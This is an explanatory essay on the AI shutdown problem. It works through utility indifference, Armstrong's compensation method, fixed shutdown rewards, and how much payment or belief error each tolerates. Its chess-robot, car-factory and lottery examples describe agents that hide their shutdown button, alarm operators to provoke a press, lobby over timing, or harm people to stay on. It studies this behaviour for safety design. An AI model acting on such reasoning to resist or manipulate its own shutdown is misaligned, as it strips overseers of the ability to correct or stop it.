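# Shutdown acceptance under small errors: utility indifference, the off-switch game and their alternatives

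## The shutdown button and the incentives around it

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an artificial agent that shuts down when people press its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This definition closely follows *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024), a paper written for decision theorists. The problem goes back to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a workshop paper that set it out as a small formal model.

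Several proposals try to remove an agent's incentives to resist shutdown or cause it. Utility indifference adds a correcting payment to the agent's goals, so the agent expects to do equally well whether or not the button is pressed. In the off-switch game, a model of one robot and one human, the robot is unsure what the human wants but confident that the human chooses well. Engineers would meet the conditions behind these proposals only approximately, so it matters how large an error each proposal can tolerate before those incentives return.

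Most software raises no such difficulty. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI laboratory DeepMind. MuZero has no information that people could turn it off and no means of stopping them, so whether it shuts down depends almost entirely on what people want. The difficulty arises when an agent can predict and influence its own shutdown. Such an agent might disable the switch, make threats or promises, copy itself to another server or block access to its power supply. Soares and colleagues add that it might build new agents that have no shutdown button.

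### Expected utility and the reason to stay on

The standard model of such an agent comes from expected utility theory. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that rank higher. For each action, the agent also has a probability for each outcome. An action's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the theory's rule as "choose the act with the highest expected utility", and an agent that always follows this rule is an expected-utility maximiser. Adding the same constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes none of its choices, because the ranking of actions stays the same.

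Words like "want" and "prefer" are shorthand here. Thornley invites readers who object to them to imagine an agent that merely acts as if it had wants, just as MuZero acts as if it wanted checkmate.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, explains the reason to avoid shutdown with a chess robot. A robot that is off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is good chess should try to stay on. In an invented example, the robot's utility is the number of games it wins today. If it leaves its shutdown button alone, there is a 40% chance that its operators will press it and the robot will win nothing. Otherwise it wins 10 games, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the robot spends the time of one game hiding the button, the chance of a press falls to 10% and it wins 9 games if no press comes. Its expected utility is then 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so a maximiser hides the button.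 It would still do so if hiding took the time of three games, since 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, which is more than 6.

The calculation contains no term for survival, and it would come out the same way with cups of coffee in place of games. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes this point in a remark quoted by Thornley: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Utility indifference*, an article on the reference site Arbital, likewise says that a paperclip-making agent would resist being switched off because it expects fewer paperclips as a result, even if it has no separate goal of survival. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) extends the chess example to a robot that predicts a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it. Killing the roboticist then becomes a useful step, because a utility function that counts only chess puts no negative weight on murder.

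The older literature calls these incentives "drives". Omohundro (2007), in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives*, used the word for tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them, rather than for instincts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the incentive from the behaviour. A model may rate continuing above stopping, but the system can resist shutdown only if it also has a policy that acts on that rating and actions that can affect the interruption. The model may also rate stopping higher, because the task is complete, another system is about to take over, or the goal itself favours authorised interruption. For example, the chess robot would gain nothing by hiding the button if it had already won all the games it could win that day.

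Researchers disagree about how common the incentive is. Soares and colleagues hold that almost any utility function gives an agent a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Behind this claim is the broader thesis that very different goals call for the same means. Gallow tested that thesis in *Instrumental Divergence* by asking what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would do, and found biases towards certain kinds of choices, such as those that leave less to chance. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends a version of the thesis but concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of a bias without its size yields "an incentive, not a prediction". Thorstad (2026) raises a different objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent may have many goals at once, including respect for people's preferences, so the fact that staying on serves one goal does not show that it serves the whole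 set. To show that resistance is likely, one has to say what the other goals are and how much each weighs.

These objections are strongest against forecasts that advanced AI will resist shutdown. They matter less to a designer, who wants a shutdown mechanism in case the AI's goals turn out wrong and cannot count on those goals to favour interruption. It is enough for the designer that an incentive to resist shutdown can easily arise.

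### Corrigibility, and a model in three steps

Soares and colleagues require at least four things of a "corrigible" agent. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the breakage. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself and builds other systems. Thornley's term "shutdownable" is narrower. A shutdownable agent shuts down when people want it to, but it need not repair its button or accept other changes.

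Soares and colleagues argue against trying to make an agent corrigible by leaving its goals as they are and adding a penalty for deceiving people or blocking the button. An agent with a reason to mislead its programmers would keep that reason under the penalty, and would also gain a reason to look for ways of influencing them that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to a cooling element added to a toaster because the heating coil burns the bread. They think a good design would leave the agent with no incentive to mislead people or block the button.

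They then study the shutdown button as corrigibility in miniature, with no expectation that anyone will fit literal buttons by their methods. The model has three steps:

1. The agent takes one action, $a_1$, from a finite set.
2. The programmers press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent makes one observation, $o$, which reveals whether they pressed it.
3. The agent takes a final action, $a_2$. Some of the available final actions count as shutting down.

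The agent has a probability $p(o; a_1)$ for each observation given each first action, and a utility function $U(a_1, o, a_2)$ over the whole sequence. It plans from the end. For every combination of first action and observation it works out the final action $A_2(a_1, o)$ that it would take, and then it chooses the first action that maximises

$$\sum_{o} p(o; a_1)\, U(a_1, o, A_2(a_1, o)).$$

The probability of a press depends on $a_1$, so the first step is where the agent can interfere. From here on, interference means any action the agent takes to raise or lower that probability.

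The programmers start with two utility functions. The normal utility function, $U_N$, is their first attempt to write down what they want from the agent's ordinary work. They want a button because $U_N$ may contain mistakes. The shutdown utility function, $U_S$, rates shutting down above everything else the agent could do at the last step. Soares and colleagues assume that somebody can write $U_S$, but they call this assumption unrealistic. For example, an agent halfway through putting up a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped its machines at once, but taking the building down first could keep parts of the agent running for days.

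The design task is to combine $U_N$ and $U_S$ into a single function $U$ that meets five requirements:

1. If the programmers press the button, the agent has reason to shut down.
2. The agent has no reason to prevent the press.
3. The agent has no reason to press the button itself or to get anyone else to press it.
4. The agent has reason to build other agents, including its own successors, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
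5. In all other respects the agent maximises $U_N$.

The first requirement rules out using $U_N$ alone: a chess robot that cares only about games would see the button press at step two and, if it could, keep playing at step three. The fifth excludes designs that are safe because they do nothing. Thornley gives a practical reason for insisting on it: if the only shutdownable agents are useless, developers may choose to build useful ones that aren't shutdownable. His own three-part statement of the problem includes all the requirements except the fourth. Soares and colleagues knew of no function that met all five.

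### Resisting shutdown and causing it

The most direct combination uses $U_N$ if the button is not pressed and $U_S$ if it is. Suppose $U_S$ assigns a fixed utility to shutting down and one unit less to anything else. After a press, the agent prefers to shut down whether that fixed utility is 0 or 20. But the amount matters a great deal before the press, because the agent weighs it against the utility it could get from its ordinary work.

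The chess robot can show this if it has a third option, spending the time of one game alarming its operators, which raises the chance that they press the shutdown button to 90%.

| First action | Chance of a press | Games won if no press comes | Expected utility if shutdown pays 0 | Expected utility if shutdown pays 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 40% | 10 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| Hide the button | 10% | 9 | 8.1 | 10.1 |
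| Alarm the operators | 90% | 9 | 0.9 | 18.9 |

With a shutdown reward of 0 the robot hides the button, and with a reward of 20 it provokes a press. Soares and colleagues proved the general version. For any action that makes a press less likely but lowers $U_N$, a low enough shutdown reward makes the agent prefer that action to leaving the button alone. Similarly, for any action that makes a press more likely but lowers $U_N$, a high enough reward makes the agent prefer it. Thornley calls an agent that reliably chooses to prevent the press "shutdown-averse" and one that reliably chooses to cause it "shutdown-seeking".

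An agent that wants to be shut down might simply press its own button if it could reach it, which would be little more than a nuisance to its owners. But a shutdown button is meant to let people stop a system that behaves badly. Soares and colleagues point out that if only the programmers can press it, the agent may do deliberate harm to convince them to. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, adds that a system seeking shutdown may make major changes in the world to ensure that its shutdown plan cannot fail, or that a backup plan will work if it does.

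Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, instead propose building agents whose only final goal is to shut down. Designers would put obstacles between the agent and its button and remove them in return for useful work. They could, for example, lock the button in a safe that only a capable hacker could open, so that an agent that learned to hack would switch itself off. To the worry about manipulation, they reply that misbehaviour would show designers what to fix. The next version might get a slow shutdown, which cuts its computing power until it cannot speed up the process, so that misbehaving would serve its goal less well than doing the work. This answer works as long as people can survive the first bad attempt and learn from it. Goldstein and Robinson grant that an agent with access to a bomb might see destroying itself, along with a large part of the population, as a way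 to reach its goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another hazard, in which an agent that comes to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake may stay on indefinitely to keep taking them.

Thorstad drops the third requirement for a different reason. He does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. An agent that reports a dangerous fault in itself makes a button press more likely, but few people would want it to keep quiet. Soares and colleagues leave room for this, noting that some actions change the chance of a press without involving manipulation, as when an agent takes extra care over a new subsystem and so reassures its programmers. They want to remove the agent's willingness to give something up merely to raise or lower that chance.

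In the chess example, some reward for shutdown between 0 and 20 removes the agent's reasons both to hide the button and to alarm the operators. Utility indifference looks for that reward, which *Human Control* (2023) describes as "carefully tuned", while the off-switch game relies on the robot's beliefs about the human. Both require the designer to get some quantity right, and it is an open question how large an error would bring back one of the two failures. Soares and colleagues address this only in a footnote, where they say that a reward close to the balancing value may be enough if manipulation takes the agent a lot of effort, but that it has to be closer if manipulation takes less effort.

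## Ties, strict preferences and the size of error a choice can absorb

Suppose an agent can let its operators switch it off, which it values at 0, or block the switch and keep working, which it values at some number $t$. It blocks the switch if $t$ is 1 and lets them switch it off if $t$ is −1. At $t = 0$ the two options have equal expected utility, so the agent has no reason to pick one over the other. If $t$ rises from 0 to 0.001, the best utility available to the agent rises by only 0.001, but blocking the switch becomes the only best option.

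Four definitions make this exact. Let $u(a)$ be the expected utility of action $a$, and let $a^*$ be a best action.

- A tie is two options with exactly equal expected utility. It affects the choice only if no other option beats them both.
- The margin is the amount by which the best option beats the next best, $m = u(a^*) - \max_{b \neq a^*} u(b)$. At a tie for best the margin is 0. If the margin is above 0, the agent strictly prefers its best option.
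- The tolerance is the largest error in a payment or a belief that leaves the agent's choice about shutdown unchanged.
- A knife-edge condition is a condition whose tolerance is zero, so that any error, however small, can change the choice. A designer who relies on $t$ being exactly 0 relies on a knife-edge condition.

The contrast between the smooth change in value and the jump in action extends far beyond this example and follows from the maximum theorem, which Claude Berge proved in 1959. Salas (2025) gives a full proof in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, and *Sequential Stability of the Value Function and the Solution Mapping* (2026) contains a more recent statement. The theorem assumes that utilities vary continuously with some parameter, such as $t$, and that the set of available options is compact (any finite list is) and also varies continuously. The best available utility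 is then a continuous function of the parameter, but the set of best options is only upper semicontinuous, a weaker condition. A small change in the parameter cannot bring in a new best option that is far from all the old ones, but it can remove some of the old ones. In the example, both options are best at $t = 0$, and only one is best at any other value of $t$.

### How much error a margin absorbs

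A margin above zero protects a choice against small errors, and the amount of protection is easy to work out. Suppose the agent misjudges every action's utility by at most $e$, so that it acts on estimates $\hat{u}(a)$ that lie within $e$ of $u(a)$. If the best action $a^*$ leads every other action $b$ by more than $2e$, then

$$\hat{u}(a^*) \;\ge\; u(a^*) - e \;>\; u(b) + e \;\ge\; \hat{u}(b),$$

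and $a^*$ still looks best. The factor of two is there because the agent may underrate the best action by $e$ and overrate its rival by $e$ at the same time. With a lead of exactly $2e$, those two errors would produce a tie.

For errors of this kind, the tolerance is half the margin. If the agent can misjudge only one option, the error must be as large as the whole margin to produce a tie. If it overrates every option by the same amount, its choice never changes. It therefore makes little sense to quote a tolerance without saying which quantity might be wrong.

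A margin between options keeps small errors from changing an agent's choice, whether it resists shutdown or accepts it. When shutdown earned no reward, the chess robot valued hiding its button at 8.1 games and leaving it alone at 6.0, a margin of 2.1. It would still hide the button if it misjudged the value of every option by 1 game.

The error can also be in the designer's model of the agent. David Levine's *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* uses $\varepsilon$ for the largest difference between a player's true payoffs and the payoffs in the economist's model. Similarly, a designer may predict an agent's behaviour from a written utility function that differs from the agent's real utilities by up to $\varepsilon$. The prediction is then safe only if the written function favours the predicted choice over every alternative by more than $2\varepsilon$.

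In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, researchers call the margin the "action gap". *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) explains that a smaller gap makes the agent more likely to confuse the best action with another, but that it loses less when it does. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) reports experiments in which the size of the gap was central to how well agents performed when they acted on approximate values. A simple change to the learning rule, meant to widen the gap, improved their results significantly.

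### What decides a tie

When several actions tie for the highest expected utility, maximising expected utility does not determine which one the agent takes. Soares and colleagues define the agent's action as "whichever action maximizes" its utility and give no rule for choosing among several that do. They prove that an agent with utility indifference will give up no normal utility, however little, to change the probability that the shutdown button is pressed. That result does not cover interference that sacrifices no normal utility. If the agent could hide the button without such a loss, it would have no reason to do so and no reason to refrain.

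When shutting down and staying on have equal value, the agent's choice may depend on a detail that nobody designed. A program that searches a list for the highest number often keeps the first one it finds when several tie, so an agent's compliance could depend on the order in which a programmer listed its actions. If the programmer changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" in the comparison, the last one wins instead. Rounding can also break the tie before any such rule applies. Most computers store decimal fractions only approximately, and in the usual format 0.1 + 0.2 comes out larger than 0.3 by a difference in the seventeenth decimal place. An agent that values shutdown at 0.3 and calculates the value of staying on as 0.1 + 0.2 would therefore stay on every time, even though the two values are equal on paper.

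An agent that breaks ties by tossing a fair coin between complying and blocking the switch complies half the time, so its chance of complying with all of ten separate shutdowns is 1 in 1,024. The same is true of an agent whose probability of choosing an option rises smoothly with that option's utility. Its behaviour doesn't jump at the tie, but only because it already resists half the time there.

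Salas discusses a closely related difficulty in bilevel optimisation, the study of problems in which a leader moves first and a follower then responds in whatever way is best for the follower. The designer of a shutdown button and the agent have roughly this relationship. In one of his examples, the leader picks a number $x$ and wants to minimise $|x| + y$. The follower then picks $y$ between 0 and 1. The follower's best choice is 0 if $x$ is negative and 1 if $x$ is positive. If $x$ is exactly 0, every choice is equally good for the follower. The leader would like $x = 0$ and $y = 0$, but cannot count on the follower choosing $y = 0$. Salas calls problems of this kind "ill-posed" until somebody adds an assumption about how the follower breaks ties.

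He describes two such assumptions. The optimistic one is that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, in which case the leader should choose $x = 0$. The pessimistic one is that the follower breaks ties in the way that hurts the leader most. The leader then loses 1 by choosing $x = 0$ but only 0.01 by choosing $x = -0.01$, because the follower now strictly prefers $y = 0$. No choice is best in this case, since $x = -0.001$ would be better still, but any slightly negative number keeps the loss close to 0.

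A designer can similarly give up a little of what the agent would otherwise achieve so that it prefers complying instead of being indifferent. Even a tiny sacrifice settles the choice if every number is exact, but it does not protect against errors larger than itself. A designer who expects errors of 0.1 therefore gains little from a margin of 0.01.

### The agent's loss and people's loss

The same estimates limit how much the agent can lose by choosing wrongly. Let $\hat{a}$ be the action that looks best to an agent whose estimates are off by at most $e$. Then

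$$u(\hat{a}) \;\ge\; \hat{u}(\hat{a}) - e \;\ge\; \hat{u}(a^*) - e \;\ge\; u(a^*) - 2e.$$

The middle step holds because $\hat{a}$ looks at least as good as $a^*$. So the agent loses at most $2e$ from the mistake, by its own measure.

Over a long series of choices the bound is looser, but the loss is still limited. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents a theorem that Singh and Yee proved in 1994 about agents that value a reward one step later at a fraction $\gamma$ of the same reward now. If the agent's estimates of long-run value are wrong by at most $e$ and it always takes the action that looks best, it loses at most $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$. Each choice can lose it up to $2\gamma e$, and later losses are discounted. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is $198e$. The survey calls the bound pessimistic but finite.

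These calculations leave out people's interests. Suppose an agent is about to cause an accident that would do people 1,000 units of harm, measured on their own scale, and its operators reach for the switch. The agent would be indifferent between shutting down and staying on, but an error has added 0.01 to the value it places on staying on. It blocks the switch and the accident happens, though the agent had only 0.01 at stake by its own measure. If the error had been 0.0001, the harm to people would still have been 1,000.

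Economics has a precedent for this mismatch in a 1985 model by Akerlof and Yellen, in which some firms are slow to adjust their wages and prices after a change in the money supply. Each such firm's loss from not adjusting is second-order in the size of the shock, while the effect on the economy is first-order. Roughly, a shock one tenth as large costs the firm one hundredth as much but still has one tenth of the effect on business activity. A firm therefore has little reason to correct behaviour that matters a good deal to everyone else. Shutdown at a tie is worse, because the harm to people may not shrink at all as the error shrinks.

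If the agent's measure never differed from people's by more than $d$ on any action, people would lose at most $2e + 2d$. But the button is for cases where the normal utility function is badly wrong, and in those cases $d$ is large. For the same reason, the trade-off in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* is little reassurance here, since frequent confusion at small gaps is tolerable only if the agent measures the loss that matters.

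### The same small bonus, three ways

An agent may not resist shutdown because its options are tied, because it strictly prefers to comply, or because it has a preferential gap. A preferential gap is a lack of preference between two options that persists when one of them becomes slightly better or worse. These agents might behave identically until staying on becomes slightly more valuable. The table uses invented numbers and gives each agent a bonus of 0.01 for staying on.

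| Reason for not resisting | Value of complying | Value of staying on | Effect of a 0.01 bonus for staying on | Bonus needed before the agent prefers to stay on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 10 | 10 | Agent now prefers to stay on | Anything above 0 |
| Strict preference for complying | 10 | 9 | None: 10 still beats 9.01 | More than 1 |
| Preferential gap | 12 on one scale, 8 on another | 10 on both scales | Agent still has no preference | More than 2 |

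The first row is a simple case of a theorem of Thornley's that Thorstad restates. If the agent can prevent a press and prefers the outcome without one, however slightly, it reliably prevents the press. The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about what follows, not about how it has treated the button. The conclusion can change if interfering itself lowers the agent's utility. Suppose that hiding the button cuts the chance of a press from 40% to 10%. A bonus of 0.01 for staying on then makes hiding worth 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 to the agent, so a loss above 0.003 from interfering is enough to stop it. Such a loss can give the agent a margin for leaving the button alone, even if it is indifferent between being on and off.

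The second row requires the agent to prefer complying when people ask for shutdown, not to prefer being off in general. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something nasty off the ground than leave it, but would rather drop it once told to. He argues that an agent that respects people's preferences would likewise not be indifferent to dodging a shutdown request. The request would also be evidence that carrying on may turn out badly. Thornley doubts that trainers could reliably make agents averse to manipulating their buttons. The two disagree about how likely an agent is to have such a preference, not about the arithmetic of the second row. The size of the preference matters too, since a margin of 1 fails against a bonus of 2. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) avoids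 that limit by giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no finite bonus can outweigh it.

The agent in the third row has no preference between complying and staying on, with or without a small bonus, but it prefers staying on with the bonus to staying on without it. No single utility scale can represent these preferences, because complying would need the same utility as both. The table therefore uses two scales, and the agent prefers one option to another only if the first scores higher on both. Complying scores 12 on one scale and 8 on the other, while staying on with the bonus scores 10.01 on both, so the agent has no preference. Once the bonus exceeds 2, staying on scores higher on both scales and the agent prefers it. If the gap between complying's two scores were wider, it would take a larger bonus to make the agent prefer staying on.

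An agent with a gap still has to choose. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a person forced to choose between options she cannot compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and so look irrational to a machine learning from her choices. An agent that chose this way would sometimes resist shutdown. But a designer can add a rule that the agent complies whenever it has no preference. At a tie, the bonus of 0.01 gives the agent a preference for staying on, so the rule no longer applies, whereas at the gap in the table the rule keeps applying until the bonus passes 2.

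## Paying an agent for being shut down, and what an error in the payment does

The simplest scheme gives an agent a fixed reward, $c$, for being shut down. Theorems 1 and 2 of Soares and colleagues show that the agent has reason to resist shutdown if $c$ is below one threshold and to cause it if $c$ is above another. The designer's margin for error is the distance between the two thresholds. Soares and colleagues did not calculate this distance, but it follows from their model in a few lines.

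### The safe range for a fixed reward

Let $v$ be the normal utility that the agent gets if it leaves the button alone and no press comes, and let $p$ be the probability of a press in that case. Leaving the button alone is then worth $(1-p)v + pc$. Suppose that interfering changes the probability of a press to $q$ and costs $k$ in normal utility. The agent bears this cost only if no press comes, because after a press it gets $c$ whatever it did before. Interfering is therefore worth $(1-q)(v-k) + qc$, and the difference between the two is

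$$(p-q)(v-c) - (1-q)k.$$

The agent interferes when this is positive. If interfering makes a press less likely, so that $q < p$, the agent resists shutdown when

$$v - c > \frac{k(1-q)}{p-q}.$$

If interfering makes a press more likely, so that $q > p$, the agent causes its own shutdown when

$$c - v > \frac{k(1-q)}{q-p}.$$

The agent leaves the button alone for any reward between these limits. In the table, $v$ is 100 and the button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the agent does nothing.

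| Interference | Chance of a press afterwards | Cost in normal utility | The agent interferes if shutdown pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the button | 10% | 1 | less than 97.75 |
| Alarm the operators | 90% | 1 | more than 100.25 |
| Hide the button cheaply | 10% | 0.01 | less than 99.9775 |
| Alarm the operators cheaply | 90% | 0.01 | more than 100.0025 |
| Make a press certain | 100% | 1 | more than 100 |

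If the agent can only hide the button or alarm the operators, and loses 1 unit of utility by doing so, the safe range for the reward runs from 97.75 to 100.25. If it loses only 0.01, the range shrinks to 99.9775 to 100.0025. This is why Soares and colleagues say in a footnote that the reward must be closer to the balancing value when the agent loses less by manipulation. If the agent loses nothing by interfering, only a reward of exactly 100 is safe.

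The table's last row is an exception to the footnote's other claim, that a rough value may be enough when manipulation greatly reduces normal utility. An agent that makes a press certain is unaffected by this loss, because the loss counts only if no press comes. It could waste 50 units of normal utility on provoking its operators and still come out ahead with any reward above 100. Soares and colleagues suggest setting the reward equal to the most normal utility available without a press, which is 100 here, the upper edge of the safe range. A designer limited to a fixed reward would do better to aim for about 98.9, halfway between 97.75 and 100.

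The lower limit also depends on the chance that the operators press the button. Suppose the agent can remove that chance entirely by giving up 1 unit of utility. If the chance is 1%, doing so is worthwhile only if shutdown gives the agent at least 100 units less than staying on. If the operators are already reaching for the button and the chance is 99%, it is worthwhile once shutdown gives about 1.01 units less. The agent's tolerance for an underpayment is therefore smallest just before a press.

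Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tested different payments on a simulated agent that plans perfectly. The agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. Each petrol car earns it 2 until people press a button to stop petrol car production, and loses it 2 after that. An electric car always earns 1. Without lobbying, people press the button after six steps. The agent can build 9 petrol cars in a step instead of 10 and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. In these runs, one round of lobbying moves the press by 0.6 of a step.

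With the original rewards, the agent lobbies to delay the button press. Holtman varied the reward for each electric car made after the press. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for delay, at 2.0 it did not lobby, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. Holtman describes lobbying as "exactly suppressed" at 2, but a range of values around 2 would probably also suppress it. A round of lobbying gives up one petrol car, worth 2, and shifts the press by 0.6 of a time step, which changes 6 cars from one kind to the other. Ignoring discounting and the rounding of time steps, lobbying is worthwhile only if the two kinds of car differ in value by more than 1/3, so any reward from about 1.67 to 2.33 would prevent it. Holtman's trial values were 0.5 apart, too widely spaced to reveal this range.

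A designer has to set such a payment before the agent starts work, but the amount needed to keep the agent indifferent may change afterwards. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery. If the win raises the value of staying on from 100 to 1,000 while the reward for shutdown stays at 100, cutting the chance of a button press from 50% to 10% is worth 0.4 × 900 = 360 to the agent. People could instead choose the payment when they press the button, but Holtman points out that the agent would then have a reason to lobby over the amount.

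### Armstrong's compensation

The alternative is to have the agent calculate the payment from its own utility function. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong proposed this in *Utility indifference* (2010), a short report that begins with an AI of uncertain motives and a person in another room with a finger on a detonator. The explosives alone would not prevent misbehaviour, since a clever AI would first take control of the detonator or the person. If the AI did not care whether the explosives went off, taking control of them would only complicate its plan. One could try to make the AI indifferent by giving destruction the same utility as successful misbehaviour, but anyone who knew the utility of misbehaviour would simply set it to zero. Armstrong wanted a method that works when nobody understands the AI's goals.

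His method picks out a chance event $X$, such as the detonation, and sorts possible worlds into groups that share the same history up to that event. In each group $E$, let $E_1$ be the worlds where the event happens and $E_0$ the worlds where it does not. Let $U(E_1)$ and $U(E_0)$ be their average utilities, weighted by probability. Armstrong leaves the utility of every world in $E_0$ alone and changes the utility of each world $\omega$ in $E_1$ from $u(\omega)$ to

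$$u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0).$$

The new average over $E_1$ is $U(E_1) - U(E_1) + U(E_0) = U(E_0)$, so the AI expects the same utility whether or not the explosives go off. For example, suppose the AI expects 100 if they do not go off. If they do, it gets either 0 or 10 with equal probability, for an average of 5. The compensation is 95, which raises those two outcomes to 95 and 105. Their average is now 100, and the AI still prefers the better one by the same 10 units.

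Armstrong preferred the event to be something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays constant whatever the AI learns. If the AI worked out beforehand that the event was certain, the compensation would depend on the average utility of worlds with probability zero, which is zero divided by zero. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a button that sends a shutdown signal along a wire, with a tiny chance that a random process blocks the signal. The agent is indifferent to whether the signal gets through, and in practice it nearly always does. The same paper applies the compensation to a change of goals. When the agent switches from one utility function to another, the compensation subtracts the utility it expects under the new function and adds the utility it would have expected under the old one if the switch had failed. This requires the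 agent's achievable utility to be bounded, since the difference between two infinite expectations is undefined.

Soares and colleagues built a variant of this compensation into their three-step model. If no press comes, the agent's utility is $U_N$. If a press comes, it is $U_S + f(a_1)$, where the correcting term depends on the agent's first action:

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1].$$

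The term adds the utility the agent would have expected if the shutdown button had not been pressed, and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Three theorems describe the result.

By Theorem 3, the agent behaves exactly like a maximiser of $U_S$ after a press, and so shuts down. The correcting term $f$ depends only on the first action, so it adds the same amount to the utility of every final action and leaves their ranking unchanged. The agent's final action after a press therefore does not depend on $f$, so $f$ can be defined in terms of that action without circularity.

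Theorem 4 is that the agent prefers whichever first action has the higher normal utility, given no press. Write $v_N(a)$ for $E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a]$. If no press comes, the agent expects $v_N(a)$. If a press comes, it expects

$$E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a] + f(a) = v_N(a).$$

Its expected utility is therefore $v_N(a)$ whatever the probability of a press, and it has no reason to pay anything to change that probability.

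By Theorem 5, the agent chooses its first action like a maximiser of $U_N$ that believes the button will not be pressed, and if no press comes it continues to maximise $U_N$. According to *Human Control*, later work proved that indifference methods remove an agent's incentive to control the shutdown instruction. Other problems remain even when the payment balances exactly. For example, the agent has no reason to keep its shutdown mechanism working.

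### An error in the correcting term

Now let the payment miss the balancing value by $\eta$, so that the agent receives $f(a) + \eta$ after a press. A positive $\eta$ is an overpayment. The agent still expects $v_N(a)$ if no press comes, but $v_N(a) + \eta$ if one does. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives

$$E[U; a] = v_N(a) + \eta\, P(\text{press}; a).$$

With an exact payment, the last term is zero. With $\eta = -1$, the agent gains 0.01 for each percentage point by which it lowers the probability of a press, so it will sacrifice up to 0.4 in normal utility to cut that probability from 0.5 to 0.1. With $\eta = +1$, it will sacrifice up to 0.4 to raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.9.

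More generally, if interference carries a utility penalty of $k$ and changes the probability of a press by $\Delta$ in the direction that the error favours, the agent interferes only when $|\eta| > k/\Delta$. Since $\Delta$ cannot exceed 1, a constant error smaller than the lowest penalty for any available interference never leads the agent to interfere. A fixed reward gives no such guarantee. The table compares the two for the same hiding and alarming actions as before, with errors measured from the balancing value of 100.

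| Kind of payment | Cost of interference | Underpayment the choice can absorb | Overpayment the choice can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward | 1 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Correcting term | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Fixed reward | 0.01 | 0.0225 | 0.0025 |
| Correcting term | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The correcting term absorbs larger overpayments because it falls whenever the agent wastes normal utility. An agent that gives up 1 unit of utility to alarm its operators also loses 1 from its payment, so it can no longer avoid the loss by making a press certain. But the overpayment the term can absorb is still proportional to the utility the agent loses by interfering, and it is zero if interfering loses none.

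The agent's gain from interfering also grows with the stakes if the error is a percentage of what the agent expects to achieve. With a payment 1% too low, cutting the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1 gains the agent 0.4 if normal work is worth 100, and 4,000 if it is worth a million. Some ways of interfering, such as sending one persuasive email, lose the agent about the same amount however valuable the work is, so they become worthwhile as the stakes rise. Others slow down all the work, so the loss grows in proportion to the work's value and the stakes don't affect whether the interference is worthwhile. With a 1% underpayment, the agent gains from any such interference that cuts the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1 and loses less than 0.4% of the work's value.

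If the payment error $\eta(a)$ varies between actions, the agent maximises $v_N(a) + \eta(a)P(\text{press}; a)$, which favours actions with large positive errors. Suppose that many actions have about the same normal utility and that their payment errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A designer who checks 20 actions at random should find an average error near 0 and a largest error of about 1.9. But the largest error should be about 3.2 among 1,000 actions and about 4.9 among a million, so an agent that compares more actions can find larger errors. It doesn't need to know that they are errors to prefer those actions, because they score higher than the rest.

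The agent can at best avoid the loss from an underpayment, by reducing the chance of a press to zero, but it can collect an overpayment in full by making a press certain. If errors go both ways, a wide search over actions is therefore likely to end with an overpaid action and a high chance of a press, so that the agent causes its own shutdown.

### Whose valuation sets the payment

The payment depends on forecasts of what the agent would achieve. These forecasts are often wrong, but the method can still work because the payment only needs to match the agent's own expectations, not what would actually happen. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) states the rule that when the agent's model of the world differs from the truth, every calculation in these methods should use the agent's model.

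Suppose an agent expects its normal work to be worth 150, when the true value is 100. If it calculates its own compensation for shutdown, it expects 150 whether or not the shutdown button is pressed, so its error cancels out. If a well-informed outsider instead sets the compensation at the true value of 100, the agent expects to lose 50 when the button is pressed, so the more accurate payment gives it a reason to resist. Cutting the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1 is then worth 20 to the agent.

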